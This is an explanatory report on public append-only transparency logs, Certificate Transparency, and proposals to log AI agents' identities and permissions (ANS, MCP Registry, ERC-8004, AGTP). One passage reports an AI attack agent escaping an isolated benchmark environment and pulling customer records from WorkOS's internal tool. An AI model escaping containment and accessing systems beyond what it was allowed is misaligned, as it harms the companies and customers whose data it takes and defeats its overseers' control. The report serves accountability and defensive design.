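# Public transparency logs for AI agents: proposals to record identities, permissions, actions and commitments

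## How a public append-only log works, and what Certificate Transparency does with one

A public transparency log is a published list that its operator can add to but cannot edit or shorten without leaving evidence. Since 2013, a system called Certificate Transparency (CT) has used such logs to monitor the organisations that issue website certificates. Several proposals would apply the same technique to AI agents, recording their identities, permissions, actions and commitments.

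An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as calling online services, paying or signing. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. The agent operator runs the software, and may be the principal or a company that the principal hires. The counterparty is the service, person or other agent that the agent deals with. Suppose a furniture maker (the principal) uses an agent run by a software company (the agent operator) to order timber from a sawmill (the counterparty), and ten times too much timber arrives. The furniture maker may have typed the wrong number, or the agent may have misread the right one. The records would show which happened, but the software company keeps them and will have to pay if they show that its agent was at fault.

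The party that keeps an agent's records is usually the one with a reason to change them, and public logs are an answer to that conflict of interest. Running the agent on one's own computer moves the conflict to the computer's owner. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a program that records the actions of agents on a personal machine in a tamper-evident log, but acknowledges that anyone with full control of the machine can stop the program, alter the stored records and rebuild the log so that it looks sound. As part of the remedy, Zhang proposes giving outsiders a fingerprint of the log so that they can notice if it changes, which a public log lets them do from the start.

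### A log with eight entries

The fingerprint is a hash, which a hash function computes from a file of any length and which always has the same length, here 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The log operator, the party that runs a public log, arranges these hashes in a structure called a Merkle tree.

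In a log with eight entries, for example, the log operator hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in neighbouring pairs and hashes each pair to get four hashes. The operator repeats the pairing and hashing to get two hashes, and then one, the root hash.

```
                    root (1-8)
                 /              \
             1-4                  5-8
           /     \              /     \
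        1-2       3-4        5-6       7-8
        / \       / \        / \       / \
       1   2     3   4      5   6     7   8
```

H(1-4) denotes the hash that covers entries 1 to 4. It is the hash of H(1-2) and H(3-4) joined together, and the root of an eight-entry log is the hash of H(1-4) and H(5-8) joined together. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives the exact construction, which also covers logs whose length is not a power of two. There, the operator puts one marker byte in front of each entry and a different one in front of each pair of hashes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a hash from the middle of the tree as an entry. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root. From time to time the log operator signs a statement of the log's size and root hash, called a checkpoint or, in older texts, a "signed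 tree head".

Suppose someone has entry 3 and a checkpoint, and wants to check whether the entry is in the log without downloading the other seven. The log operator sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: H(4), H(1-2) and H(5-8). The checker hashes entry 3, then hashes the result together with H(4) to get H(3-4). Combining that with H(1-2) in the same way gives H(1-4), and combining H(1-4) with H(5-8) gives a root. If this root matches the one in the checkpoint, entry 3 is in the log, because finding other hashes that lead to the same root would mean breaking the hash function.

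A consistency proof shows that the entries in an earlier version of the log are unchanged in a later one. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday, so that its root was the hash of H(1-4) and H(5-6), and the checker kept that checkpoint. Today the log has eight entries, and the log operator sends H(1-4), H(5-6) and H(7-8). The checker recomputes yesterday's root from the first two hashes. To recompute today's root, the checker combines H(5-6) and H(7-8) into H(5-8), then combines that with H(1-4). If both roots match their checkpoints, the first six entries have not changed. If the log operator had altered entry 2 overnight, H(1-4) would have changed, and no single value of H(1-4) would produce both roots.

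These proofs stay small as the log grows because each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. Zhang measured an inclusion proof of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 entries. For a log of about a billion entries (2 to the power of 30), the proof is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A consistency proof for a log of the same size needs at most one more hash.

### What the proofs leave open

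None of this ensures that an entry is true. If the software company logs that the furniture maker asked for 5,000 boards when the request was for 500, the log will preserve the false figure just as it would the correct one.

Proofs also cannot reveal that someone failed to log an entry they should have logged. A consistency proof covers only the entries in the log, and an order that was never logged leaves no gap in the tree.

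The last weakness is that a log operator can keep two trees, sign checkpoints for both, and show one to the furniture maker and the other to the sawmill. Each of them can then receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs for years. This is called equivocation, and they can detect it only by comparing checkpoints. They would then hold two signed checkpoints for the same tree size with different roots, and the operator could not deny signing either. But the basic protocol gives them no way to compare checkpoints. Laurie and colleagues concede that without one it is "necessary to treat each log as a trusted third party", even though the technique is meant to reduce the need for trust.

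People and rules outside the mathematics have to fill these gaps, and CT is where they have had the longest trial.

### A certificate from issue to browser

A website certificate is a signed statement that a certain cryptographic key belongs to a certain web address. Browsers use it to tell the real site from an impostor. Hundreds of certificate authorities (CAs) sign these certificates, and in general any CA can sign for any address, so a single bad one puts every site at risk. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. The owners of the addresses had no list they could check for certificates they had never requested.

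Certificate Transparency (CT) supplies the list, and its first public log opened in 2013. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013), also known as RFC 6962, set out the protocol. RFC 9162, an experimental specification by Laurie and colleagues, formally replaced it in 2021, but Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, knew of no implementation that had adopted this second version. Browsers still use the first version, with additional rules of their own.

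Suppose the sawmill wants a certificate for its website. It asks a CA, which checks that the sawmill controls the address. The CA then signs a precertificate, which has the same contents as the final certificate but is not accepted by browsers, and sends it to two or more logs. Once the CA has signed the precertificate, others may hold it accountable for any errors in the contents as though it had issued the final certificate.

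Each log operator's server checks that the precertificate traces back to a CA the log accepts, which keeps out junk entries, and returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The SCT is a promise to add the entry to the tree within a set time, the maximum merge delay, which is usually 24 hours for logs of the original type. The CA copies the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the sawmill.

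When a customer visits the site, the browser checks the CA's signature and the signatures on the SCTs. According to Treitz, none of the browsers in a comparison of their public policies asks a log for an inclusion proof. The reasons are efficiency and privacy, since the request would tell the log operator which site the customer was visiting. The browser therefore relies on a signed promise to log the certificate, and someone else has to check whether the log operator kept that promise.

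That somebody may be a monitor, which reads log entries to find wrong ones. It downloads the new entries, recomputes the root, compares it with the checkpoint, and alerts the sawmill if it finds a certificate for the sawmill's address that the sawmill did not order. A log operator may serve a checkpoint as old as the merge delay, so Laurie and colleagues put the longest time that a bad certificate can circulate unseen at twice that delay, or two days if the delay is 24 hours.

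### Five questions to ask of any log

*The Architecture of Accountability*, a talk by Blauzvern, an engineer on Google's open-source security team, describes transparent systems by their roles: someone makes a claim, someone relies on it, a verifier can check it, and an arbiter acts when it is false. One example is a log of one's own lunches, kept for a nutritionist. The talk puts only question marks for the verifier and arbiter, and the log would be of little use even if its tree worked perfectly. Blauzvern notes that many prototypes exist for agents and tells their builders to work out these roles.

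Five questions apply to the agent logs in the proposals: who submits entries, who enforces inclusion by refusing to deal with anything that is not in a log, who monitors the logs, what prevents equivocation, and what limits capture, meaning control of a log or its rules by a party whose interests conflict with its purpose.

Anyone may submit a certificate to a CT log, but CAs do nearly all of it, since a certificate without signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) is close to useless on the public web. For years Chrome relied on that commercial pressure alone. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) now also requires CAs that Chrome trusts to log every precertificate before they issue the certificate, starting on 15 June 2026. On 1 June, DigiCert, a large CA, stopped letting customers opt out of logging as a result, according to its *Logging public TLS SSL certificates in to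 public CT logs*.

Browsers enforce Certificate Transparency. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days and from three for longer ones, and at least two of the logs must have different operators. Apple and Mozilla require the same numbers. Browsers reject certificates that fall short, even when the fault is clerical. In late 2025, several certificate authorities (CAs) used SCTs from two new DigiCert logs that Chrome had accepted and Apple had not. *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*, on agwa.name, explained that certificates that depended on either log would not work on Apple devices.

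Enforcement outside browsers is patchy. Some applications check SCTs against old copies of Google's list of approved logs. DigiCert reported that Google could not identify the developers, so it planned to warn them by deliberately breaking these applications for up to four hours at a time between July and November 2026. Chrome avoids this problem by not enforcing CT when its own copy of the list is more than 70 days out of date.

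**Monitoring.** The logs don't detect wrongly issued certificates, so domain owners have to check the entries themselves or pay someone to do it. There is a lot to check. SSLMate, a company that sells monitoring, keeps a 51-terabyte database of the contents of every CT log. Monitoring is possible because the sawmill knows which certificates it asked for and can recognise a wrong one on sight, which a stranger reading the same entry could not do.

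CT's protection is weakest against equivocation, in which a log presents conflicting views to different parties. Requiring two operators helps, because a dishonest CA must then find two dishonest log operators. Browser makers also check the logs. Apple bars any log that equivocates, and Google tests whether logs look the same from every point of view. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes near-real-time tests of availability, inclusion and consistency, with engineers on rotation who aim to respond within a day.

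Treitz's formal analysis examines how much CT leaves to trust, using an automated prover to search a model of CT for attacks. The prover confirmed that CT identifies the CA responsible for a false certificate if the logs are honest, but found a counterexample when they are dishonest. In it, a corrupt CA issues a certificate, and a corrupt log operator supplies the SCT but hides the entry. An honest monitor who later checks the log finds nothing and blames nobody.

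Treitz also tested two fixes, SCT auditing and gossip. In SCT auditing, Chrome users who opt in send Google a random selection of the certificates and SCTs they encounter, and Google checks that the logs contain them. This removed the need to assume that logs are honest, but gossip, in which parties pass checkpoints among themselves, did not. However, users who take part in SCT auditing reveal some of their browsing history to Google, and the auditor is a single company.

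Another remedy is a witness, an independent party that checks and countersigns checkpoints. Other kinds of transparency log already share a specification for witnesses, but Chrome counts only SCTs when it tests a certificate, and Apple does not mention countersignatures in its requirements for logs.

**Capture.** No single log operator can control CT, because CAs can use others. Treitz counted seven or eight trusted operators per browser. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced that, for certificates issued from April 2022, Chrome would stop requiring an SCT from a Google-run log and instead ask for SCTs from two distinct operators.

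Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* lets Google remove a log from Chrome's list of approved logs "at any time, and for any reason". Apple reserves similar discretion over its own list. Firefox recognises the logs on Google's list, and Mozilla sends applicants to Google's programme. Google also runs and audits logs, makes the most important browser, and decides which logs Chrome and Firefox accept. CT has worked reasonably well under this arrangement, but the log's design does little to stop Google from abusing its position. The main safeguards are Google's own interest in a safe web and the existence of Apple as an independent browser maker.

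### The change of format in 2025 and 2026

A recent change to the logs is an example of that power in use. The original logs compute a new answer to each query. The newer type, static-ct-api, publishes the tree as ordinary files, called "tiles", which readers download and assemble. DeBlasio (2025) announced in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* that Chrome would count SCTs from the new logs as long as each certificate also had one from an old log. The new logs must publish entries within one minute. By Laurie and colleagues' method of calculation, this shortens the blind spot from two days to two minutes.

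Nine months later, DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, reported that approved logs of the new type were available from three operators and proposed dropping the requirement for a log of the old type. Chrome's current policy no longer includes that requirement. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, set 28 February 2026 as the date on which Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that also runs logs, would shut down all its old ones.

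MerkleMap, a certificate search service, objects in *Static Certificate Transparency* that the new format spread through Chrome's market position instead of a standards body, and that it lacks functions the old logs offered, such as looking up a proof by an entry's hash. The complaint about process has some merit because the decision was Google's, although DeBlasio publicly asked for objections before dropping the old requirement.

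Google (2026) is developing a larger change, Merkle Tree Certificates, in which a compact proof from a Merkle tree replaces the usual chain of signatures. Signatures that can resist quantum computers are bulky, and Google has no immediate plan to accept conventional certificates that use them. With the new certificates, the browser would receive proof of inclusion, whereas today it accepts a promise of inclusion. Digital Watch's *Chrome unveils 3-phase quantum-resistant HTTPS upgrade with Merkle Tree Certificates* reports that selected CT log operators are due to join in early 2027, with rules for CAs to follow by the third quarter.

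### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the network company that uses it. Cloudflare runs a public service there that millions of devices use to look up the numeric addresses of websites. Anyone with one of these certificates and its private key could have impersonated that service to a device that trusted Fina, if they could also intercept the device's traffic.

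Outsiders found the certificates because Fina had entered them in CT logs. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), a post on Hacker News raised the alarm on 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first certificate was issued. Cloudflare's engineers missed two reports to the company's own disclosure programme and noticed the problem only when a message reached a public mailing list on 3 September. Fina revoked the last three live certificates the next morning. It said staff had typed the wrong address during internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

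Cloudflare operates CT logs and sells a monitoring service, so it is about as well equipped to read the logs as any company. It still missed all twelve certificates, and it gave three reasons. Its monitor did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numeric addresses, its filters were too crude for the number of certificates it manages, and it had not turned on alerts for all its domains because they were so noisy. Cloudflare has since stopped emailing customers about certificates it issued for them itself, so that the remaining alerts are worth opening.

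Enforcement played almost no part in the discovery. Chrome, Apple, Mozilla and Android did not trust Fina by default, so their rules put no pressure on it, but Microsoft's list of trusted CAs did include it. Most programs that consult directory services like Cloudflare's do not ask for SCTs. Cloudflare called the detection lucky, and it was, because programs that trusted Fina and did not check for SCTs would have accepted its test certificates even if Fina had kept them out of the logs.

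## Recording who an agent is: public registries of identities, agent cards and tool servers

A Certificate Transparency entry binds a key to a web address, and the owner of the address can tell whether the entry is correct. An identity entry for an AI agent similarly ties the agent's name to something outside the log, which may be a cryptographic key, a domain name, a software version or a legal person. Most proposals combine two or three of these.

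Suppose the sawmill also uses an agent to take orders, and the furniture maker's agent is about to pay it. A key would show that today's invoice was signed with the same secret as last month's, but anyone can make a new key for free. A domain name costs a few dollars a year, and an automated check can confirm who controls it, though owners sell domains and let them lapse. A version number identifies the software the sawmill claims to be running. Only a legal person, meaning a company or an individual, can be sued over the timber. Legal identity is also the hardest of the four to establish, since someone has to check the applicant against a company register or a passport.

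Chan and co-authors make the general case for identifiers in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They describe a user who cannot check whether a system has a safety certification, an investigator who does not know whom to investigate after an incident, and a malfunctioning system that nobody knows how to get shut down. They propose giving each instance of a system, such as one chat session with Claude 3, an ID that people dealing with it could use to look up relevant information, much as a particular Boeing 747 has its own identity in addition to its type. They consider IDs most warranted for systems that could have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people. Most later registries identify something broader than an instance, typically a service at an address, which may have many copies running at once.

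### One registration in the Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS), from the domain seller GoDaddy, is the closest of these registries to CT. Its original version had no cryptographic log, but the second version added one. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, draft of April 2026) sets out the whole procedure.

Suppose the sawmill runs its agent at orders.sawmill.example and wants to register version 1.0.0. The sawmill applies to a registration authority, the body that checks applications and passes them to the log. The application must give the domain name, the version number, a display name and at least one address where the agent answers. It must also contain a public key for the authority to certify, while the matching private key stays with the sawmill.

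The authority first checks that the sawmill controls the domain. It uses ACME, the protocol that CAs such as Let's Encrypt already use to issue website certificates automatically. The authority challenges the sawmill to publish a particular value, either on its website or in its records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns names into network addresses. An impostor who doesn't control the domain can't publish the value in either place.

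The agent then gets two certificates. The server certificate is an ordinary website certificate from a public CA, and covers orders.sawmill.example regardless of which version is running there. The identity certificate covers the full ANS name, ans://v1.0.0.orders.sawmill.example, which includes the version number, so each version needs a new certificate. Industry rules forbid public CAs from putting a name of that form in a website certificate, so a private CA must issue it, and the registration authority may run that CA itself. CT logs do not accept certificates from a private CA, so ANS needs its own log to make identity certificates public.

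The sawmill may also submit the contents of its agent card, a small file that lists what the agent can do, which protocols it uses and where to reach it. The authority hashes the contents and puts the hash in the log entry, so anyone can later check whether the card on the sawmill's website still matches the registered one. The draft's examples don't quite match each other, because the sample application includes card contents but the resulting log entry has no field for the hash.

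The authority then signs the entry and sends it to the log, which checks the signature and adds it. Up to this moment the registration is a row in the authority's database, and the sawmill can cancel it without leaving a trace. Afterwards any change needs another entry. On the pattern of the draft's sample, the sawmill's entry would look roughly like this:

```
event                 AGENT_REGISTERED
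name                  ans://v1.0.0.orders.sawmill.example
provider              PID-1107
legal entity          (optional code)
identity certificate  SHA256:5e1c...
server certificate    SHA256:a90b...
domain check          ACME-DNS-01
issued                5 March 2026
expires               5 October 2026
authority             id-A
```

The provider number identifies whoever controls the domain, who may not have written the software. If a hosting company registers the agent on the sawmill's behalf, the number belongs to the hosting company, and the sawmill appears only if someone fills in the optional code.

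Finally, the sawmill receives its certificates and a set of DNS records to publish, one of which points to the log entry. GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation*, which describes the company's working service, puts the DNS step before the log entry. That order makes more sense because the draft's sample log entry lists the DNS records as already in place, but under the draft's sequence the sawmill would not yet have published them.

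When the sawmill changes the agent's code or settings, it has to register the agent again under a new number. The log adds a second entry that refers to the first, and both versions stay active until the sawmill retires the old one. Restoring an earlier version also requires a new number. Making a one-line fix by hand would require a new key, a new domain check, a new certificate and new DNS records, but Courtney and colleagues expect a software kit to reduce this to one command. If the code is unchanged and only the certificate is expiring, the log records a renewal instead.

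The draft claims only that the mechanisms "prove which version was declared and when", not which version is running.

### ANS after its move to the Linux Foundation

On 10 November 2026, the Agent Name Service (ANS) became a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. The foundation announced a seven-document specification and called it "now formalized", but the project's home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the documents as drafts under active development.

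*Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (Le Fil IA, 2026) gives the best account of what the seven documents require, though it deserves some caution because it is a machine-written summary of an article in the French outlet ActuIA. It lists all seven, ANS-0 to ANS-6, as version 0.1.0 or 0.2.0. On 16 November a GoDaddy employee proposed changing their status to "Active", but the project had not adopted the change by 19 November.

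If the summary is right, ANS now requires less than it did in April. Control of a host name is the only compulsory proof of identity. The identity certificate, which the April draft required of every applicant, is now optional. The documents leave out delegation, in which one party acts for another. They also postpone support for attaching a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a standard code for companies and other organisations, although the foundation's June announcement mentioned it. Two other kinds of organisational identifier are active, but did:web relies on a domain name and did:key on a public key, so neither helps the furniture maker identify a legal person.

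Before trusting the sawmill's agent, the furniture maker's agent checks that the log contains the sawmill agent's certificate, that the registration is still valid, and that the sawmill's agent holds the matching private key. It can do this offline with a registration receipt from the log and a short-lived status token. An offline check can miss a revocation made up to two hours and ten minutes earlier, according to Le Fil IA.

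Eleven organisations support the project, and CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* lists Cisco, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Infoblox and Salesforce among them. The Linux Foundation also points to two directories of agents that work with ANS identities. Neither figure measures how many agents have an ANS name or how many counterparties check one. CircleID also reports that a Cloud Security Alliance review in June found mock cryptography for demonstration in the project's reference code. The code now includes a registration authority, a log and an offline verifier.

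### Registries that are ordinary databases or files

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A tool server is a program that offers functions over this protocol, such as searching a company's stock list. The official MCP Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, is a public catalogue of these servers. It stores a description of each server and the location of its software, but not the software itself.

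A publisher proves its right to a name by logging in to GitHub or by showing that it controls a domain. Only the sawmill, for example, could publish under a name derived from sawmill.example. Each entry has a version number, and the registry's rules forbid changing an entry's details after publication. But the registry is an ordinary database that issues no checkpoints or inclusion proofs. If its operators altered an old entry, only someone who had kept a copy could tell, and they could not prove that their copy was genuine. About two months after the launch, the MCP project counted close to 2,000 servers in the registry. Few other identity registries in the field have a published count, although this one is a year old and covers tools rather than agents.

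The agent cards that ANS hashes come from Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents that Google released in 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation. Since version 0.3, an agent's operator can sign its card. A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key approved the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that everyone received the same card. The sawmill could sign one card for the furniture maker and a different one for a rival, and both signatures would be valid. The operator can also replace the card at any time, because it is a file on the operator's own website. If a public log held the hash of a single card, a customer who was given a different one could discover this by comparing its hash with the entry. This is a good reason for ANS to log card hashes, but unfortunately submitting the card is optional.

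### Blockchain, DNS and platform records

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agent registries on Ethereum, a public blockchain whose history is stored on many independent computers. It went live on Ethereum's main network in January 2026. Registering an agent creates a token, and whoever holds the token's key controls the registration. The token points to a file with the agent's description and addresses. Two companion registries hold ratings of agents and the results of checks on their work.

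The blockchain preserves every registration and every later change to the pointer, so the record is append-only, though it may contain little information. If the pointer leads to an ordinary web page, the owner can rewrite the page without the blockchain recording the change. If the pointer contains a hash of the file, as it does in some storage systems, a new file needs a new pointer, and the change is visible. The owner can also sell the token, which transfers the agent's number and past ratings to the buyer. Anyone who pays the transaction fee can register without giving a legal name.

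DNSid comes from Identity Digital, which runs internet domains and spun the work off as a company called Known in September 2026. According to CircleID, the owner publishes a single signed text record in the DNS. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes the aim as a lasting identity with an accountable party behind it, which people can still trace after the key changes or the domain changes hands. This is the right aim for a dispute that begins a year after the order. However, the DNS gives out only the current value of a record and keeps no public history, so tracing an identity back through two owners requires a separate archive that is as hard to tamper with as a log.

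The remaining scheme is built around a log. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) specifies how to log the identities used in AGTP, a proposed protocol for agents' traffic. A "governance platform" creates each agent by signing a permanent origin document, and the hash of that document becomes the agent's ID. The log must accept five types of event: issuing an identity, revoking it, and suspending, reinstating or deprecating the agent. Each platform runs its own log, and only that platform may add to it.

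Agents cannot forge, alter or omit their own records because they do not have the platform's signing key, and Hood counts this as a strength. But the furniture maker has little reason to fear that the agent will tamper with the records. The problem in the timber dispute was that the software company kept them. If the same company were the governance platform, it would sign every statement about its own agents, run the log that holds the statements, and decide what to leave out.

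The draft also contains a circular step. A new agent's log entry must include the agent's ID, and the log must reject the entry unless the ID equals the hash of the origin document. But the platform is supposed to compute the ID only after the log accepts the entry, from an origin document that includes the log's proof of acceptance. Hashing the document without the proof would solve the problem, and a later revision may well do so. The draft's expiry date is 27 November 2026.

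| Scheme | Key | Domain name | Software version | Legal person | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANS, April 2026 draft | Yes | Yes | As declared | Optional | Append-only log |
| ANS, November 2026 documents | Optional identity certificate | Yes | As declared | LEI postponed | Append-only log |
| MCP Registry | No server key | Domain or GitHub account | As declared | No | Ordinary database |
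| A2A signed card | Yes | Address given in the card | As declared | Provider's name, unverified | File on the operator's website |
| ERC-8004 | Token holder's key | Optional | Not required | No | Blockchain, with details in an outside file |
| DNSid | Signed record | Yes | Not part of its aim | An accountable party is the aim | DNS record |
| AGTP log | Optional certificate | Not the basis of the ID | No event for a change | Issuing platform only | Append-only log for each platform |

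### A look-alike domain

Courtney and colleagues open with an example of impersonation. A company tells its payment agent to send $50,000 to the agent that handles a supplier's invoices. An attacker has registered a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtained a valid website certificate for it. The payment agent can confirm that the certificate is valid, but it cannot detect that the domain does not belong to the supplier.

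The minimum ANS registration would probably not help. The attacker controls the look-alike domain, so the attacker can pass the ACME check, receive both certificates and get an entry in the log, all without a false statement in the entry. The attacker's agent could also pass even the strictest verification tier in the April draft, because all the tiers test whether the agent belongs to the domain, not whether the domain belongs to the supplier.

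The optional legal entity identifier (LEI) is meant to close this gap, and a paying agent that already had the supplier's code from a contract could look for it. But LEIs are public, so an attacker could copy the supplier's code into an application. The field is therefore useful only if the registration authority verifies it. The April draft provides for a separate check of the organisation "when applicable", and the November documents postpone the LEI part. Of the DNS proposals, Groundmark addresses the problem most directly. It is a project of Elliot Noss, the former head of the domain company Tucows. According to Domain Brief, an identity service confirms the details of the party that runs the agent and must disclose how it checked them. A counterparty could then refuse to rely on a service that checks only an email address.

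A log helps in two ways that a certificate alone does not. The real supplier can search it for names similar to its own, as website owners already do with CT. The log also shows when an agent was registered, so a payment agent should stop and ask if a supplier of ten years' standing has an invoicing agent that was registered only a few days ago. Both checks depend on someone making them before the money is sent, and neither helps much when a company is dealing with a supplier for the first time.

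Domains that change hands are harder to handle, because the attacker then has the right name. If the sawmill let its domain lapse, a buyer could register a new agent there and inherit the name's reputation. The April draft requires an authority to revoke an existing registration when a different provider registers at the same address. It also requires the domain check to be repeated at each renewal and new version. The log would at least show the old registration under another provider number, which a DNS record or a website would not reveal.

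### A model changed without a new version

The second failure described in the April draft involves an agent whose name is genuine. A supplier's agent passes a security audit, and the supplier then quietly replaces the model behind it. The certificate and the address still work, but the audit describes software that is no longer running.

ANS requires a new version and a new entry for every change to an agent, but it cannot detect unregistered changes. The registration authority never sees the agent's code or model. The integrity monitors described in the draft compare DNS records and agent cards with their logged hashes, and a supplier can swap the model without changing either. A supplier that rents its model from an AI company may not know exactly when the model changed. Registering every small fix is also tedious, which gives operators another reason to leave some changes unregistered.

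The other schemes have the same weakness. None of AGTP's five event types covers a change of model, and an agent's origin document stays the same for its whole life. The MCP Registry freezes the description of a tool server, but the behavior of a server that runs on its publisher's machines can change while the description stays the same. ERC-8004 does not call for a version.

An entry still has some value after the fact. Suppose the sawmill's agent begins to misread quantities in June, and a court orders the sawmill to hand over its internal records, which show a new model from 1 June. If the log shows only version 1.0.0 from March onwards, the sawmill cannot claim that it declared the change at the time. Together, the log and the internal records show that the sawmill broke the rule on declaring changes, and when, though the log alone would not have revealed this.

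Detecting the swap as it happens would require evidence from the machine that runs the model. Courtney and colleagues suggest two possible sources for future work. One is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which code it has loaded. The other is a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that a computation used a certain program without revealing the program. Until something like this is in use, the version in an identity entry is an unverified claim by the operator, though the operator cannot change it once it is recorded.

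### The WorkOS intrusion

On 30 October 2026, WorkOS, which sells login and identity software, found that someone had pulled records in bulk from an internal sales tool. The records included customers' contact details, account histories and excerpts from sales calls and support conversations. WorkOS published its first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), on 2 November. It said the intruder had used an AI-assisted attack framework, but it did not name anyone.

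The notice led the person responsible, a security researcher, to write to WorkOS between 3 and 5 November. The researcher explained that an agent had escaped from an isolated environment. The researcher had been running cybersecurity benchmarks with ARTEX, a framework for AI-driven attacks. WorkOS's follow-up, *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), says that the company and an outside forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's own logs. The researcher confirmed that they had deleted the data and had not shared it.

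In CircleID's reading, the agent had crossed a company boundary and "carried nothing that said who answered for it". WorkOS does not describe the incident that way, but its timeline is consistent with that reading. The agent first gained access on 25 October, and WorkOS did not have the name of the person behind it until at least nine days later. WorkOS could use its logs to confirm the researcher's account, but not to identify the researcher. Someone with worse intentions would not have come forward, and the case might still be open.

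Chan and co-authors had described this situation, in which an investigator does not know whom to investigate. It is unclear whether a public registry would have solved it. ANS names belong to agents that answer at their own addresses, but this agent was calling someone else's service. ANS does let a calling agent present an identity certificate, but the service has to ask for one. The WorkOS tool was open to the internet and accepted a predictable password meant for developers' own machines. Requiring either a registered identity or a stronger password would have kept the agent out. WorkOS also lists missing rate limits and slow detection among the causes, and says that proper controls would have limited or prevented the incident.

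A researcher testing an attack agent in a sealed environment also has no reason to register it publicly, because they don't expect it to interact with anyone outside. It would be better for the test environment to attach an ID to each running agent and to everything the agent sends, which is close to what Chan and co-authors proposed for instances. WorkOS would then have had someone to contact on 30 October, provided that the agent still carried the ID after it escaped.

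## Recording what an agent is allowed to do: logging authority grants instead of every action

An ID on the agent that got into WorkOS's sales tool would not have shown what the person behind it had authorised it to do. For that, WorkOS would have needed an authority grant: a signed statement that an agent may do certain things, within limits and until a date. The furniture maker's grant to its purchasing agent might look like this:

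```
principal       furniture.example
agent key       SHA256:77d0...
scope           order timber from sawmill.example
limit           1,000 boards an order, $20,000 a month
valid           1 March to 31 August 2026
may delegate    yes, one level
```

The agent key is the public half of a key pair, and the agent shows that the grant belongs to it by signing with the private half. The last line lets the agent pass some of its authority to another agent, which cannot pass it any further. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for leaders of public services and businesses, summarises a permission as "what, how much, until when" and adds that a service should check whether the person has cancelled it.

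A grant differs from an identity, which stays the same when the agent gains or loses grants. It also differs from a record of an action, such as an order for 500 boards on 4 May, which shows one use of the grant. The sawmill can check a grant before accepting an order, while a record of the order exists only afterwards.

### The case for logging grants

There should be far fewer grants than actions. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an agent holds three grants, each renewed every 30 days, and makes 2,000 calls a day to other services. Ten million such agents would hold 30 million grants, and renewing them would add a million log entries a day, or about 12 a second. Logging the agents' calls would add 20 billion entries a day. At a kilobyte per entry, a log of calls would reach the size of SSLMate's 51-terabyte database of CT logs in two and a half days, and a log of grants would take about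 140 years.

That gap depends on how long the grants last. If each one lasted half an hour, the same agents would add 1.44 billion entries a day. If every call went through a new sub-agent with its own grant, there would be as many grants as calls. A log could have fewer entries if it recorded only the standing permission that the principal signs, but then nobody could use it to check the short-lived credentials that software derives from that permission.

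A grant also comes from an identifiable party, either the principal or a service acting for the principal, so there is someone to ask about it. Tracing a grant to that party works better for companies than for individuals, who rarely have a key that strangers can connect to them. It doesn't work for agents that carry no grant. Loosemore points out that some agents use the customer's own browser or app session, so the service they contact may receive the same cookies and account details as it would from the customer.

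The comparison with certificates is the strongest part of the argument. The furniture maker knows which agents it has authorised, so it can recognise a grant it never made, just as the sawmill can recognise a certificate it never ordered. It could not pick out an unauthorised call from a list of 2,000 a day. The comparison is closest when someone other than the principal signs the grant, as a CA signs a certificate. A company that issues permissions for its customers could issue one that a customer never approved. If the furniture maker signs its own grants, someone would normally have to steal its key to forge one.

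### How existing grant formats work

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) defines authenticated delegation as letting a third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has the permissions it needs. The user creates a digital authorisation for a particular agent, and the service checks it. South and colleagues say this need not differ much from how a calendar app gets access to someone's calendar today. They propose extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which many websites already use for logins and permissions, with credentials for agents.

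OAuth lets someone give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. When the account holder approves a request, an authorisation server issues an access token with a scope, an expiry time and an intended recipient. Many of these are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Anyone who read a valid bearer token in a public log could use it, so the log would have to record a hash or description of the token instead.

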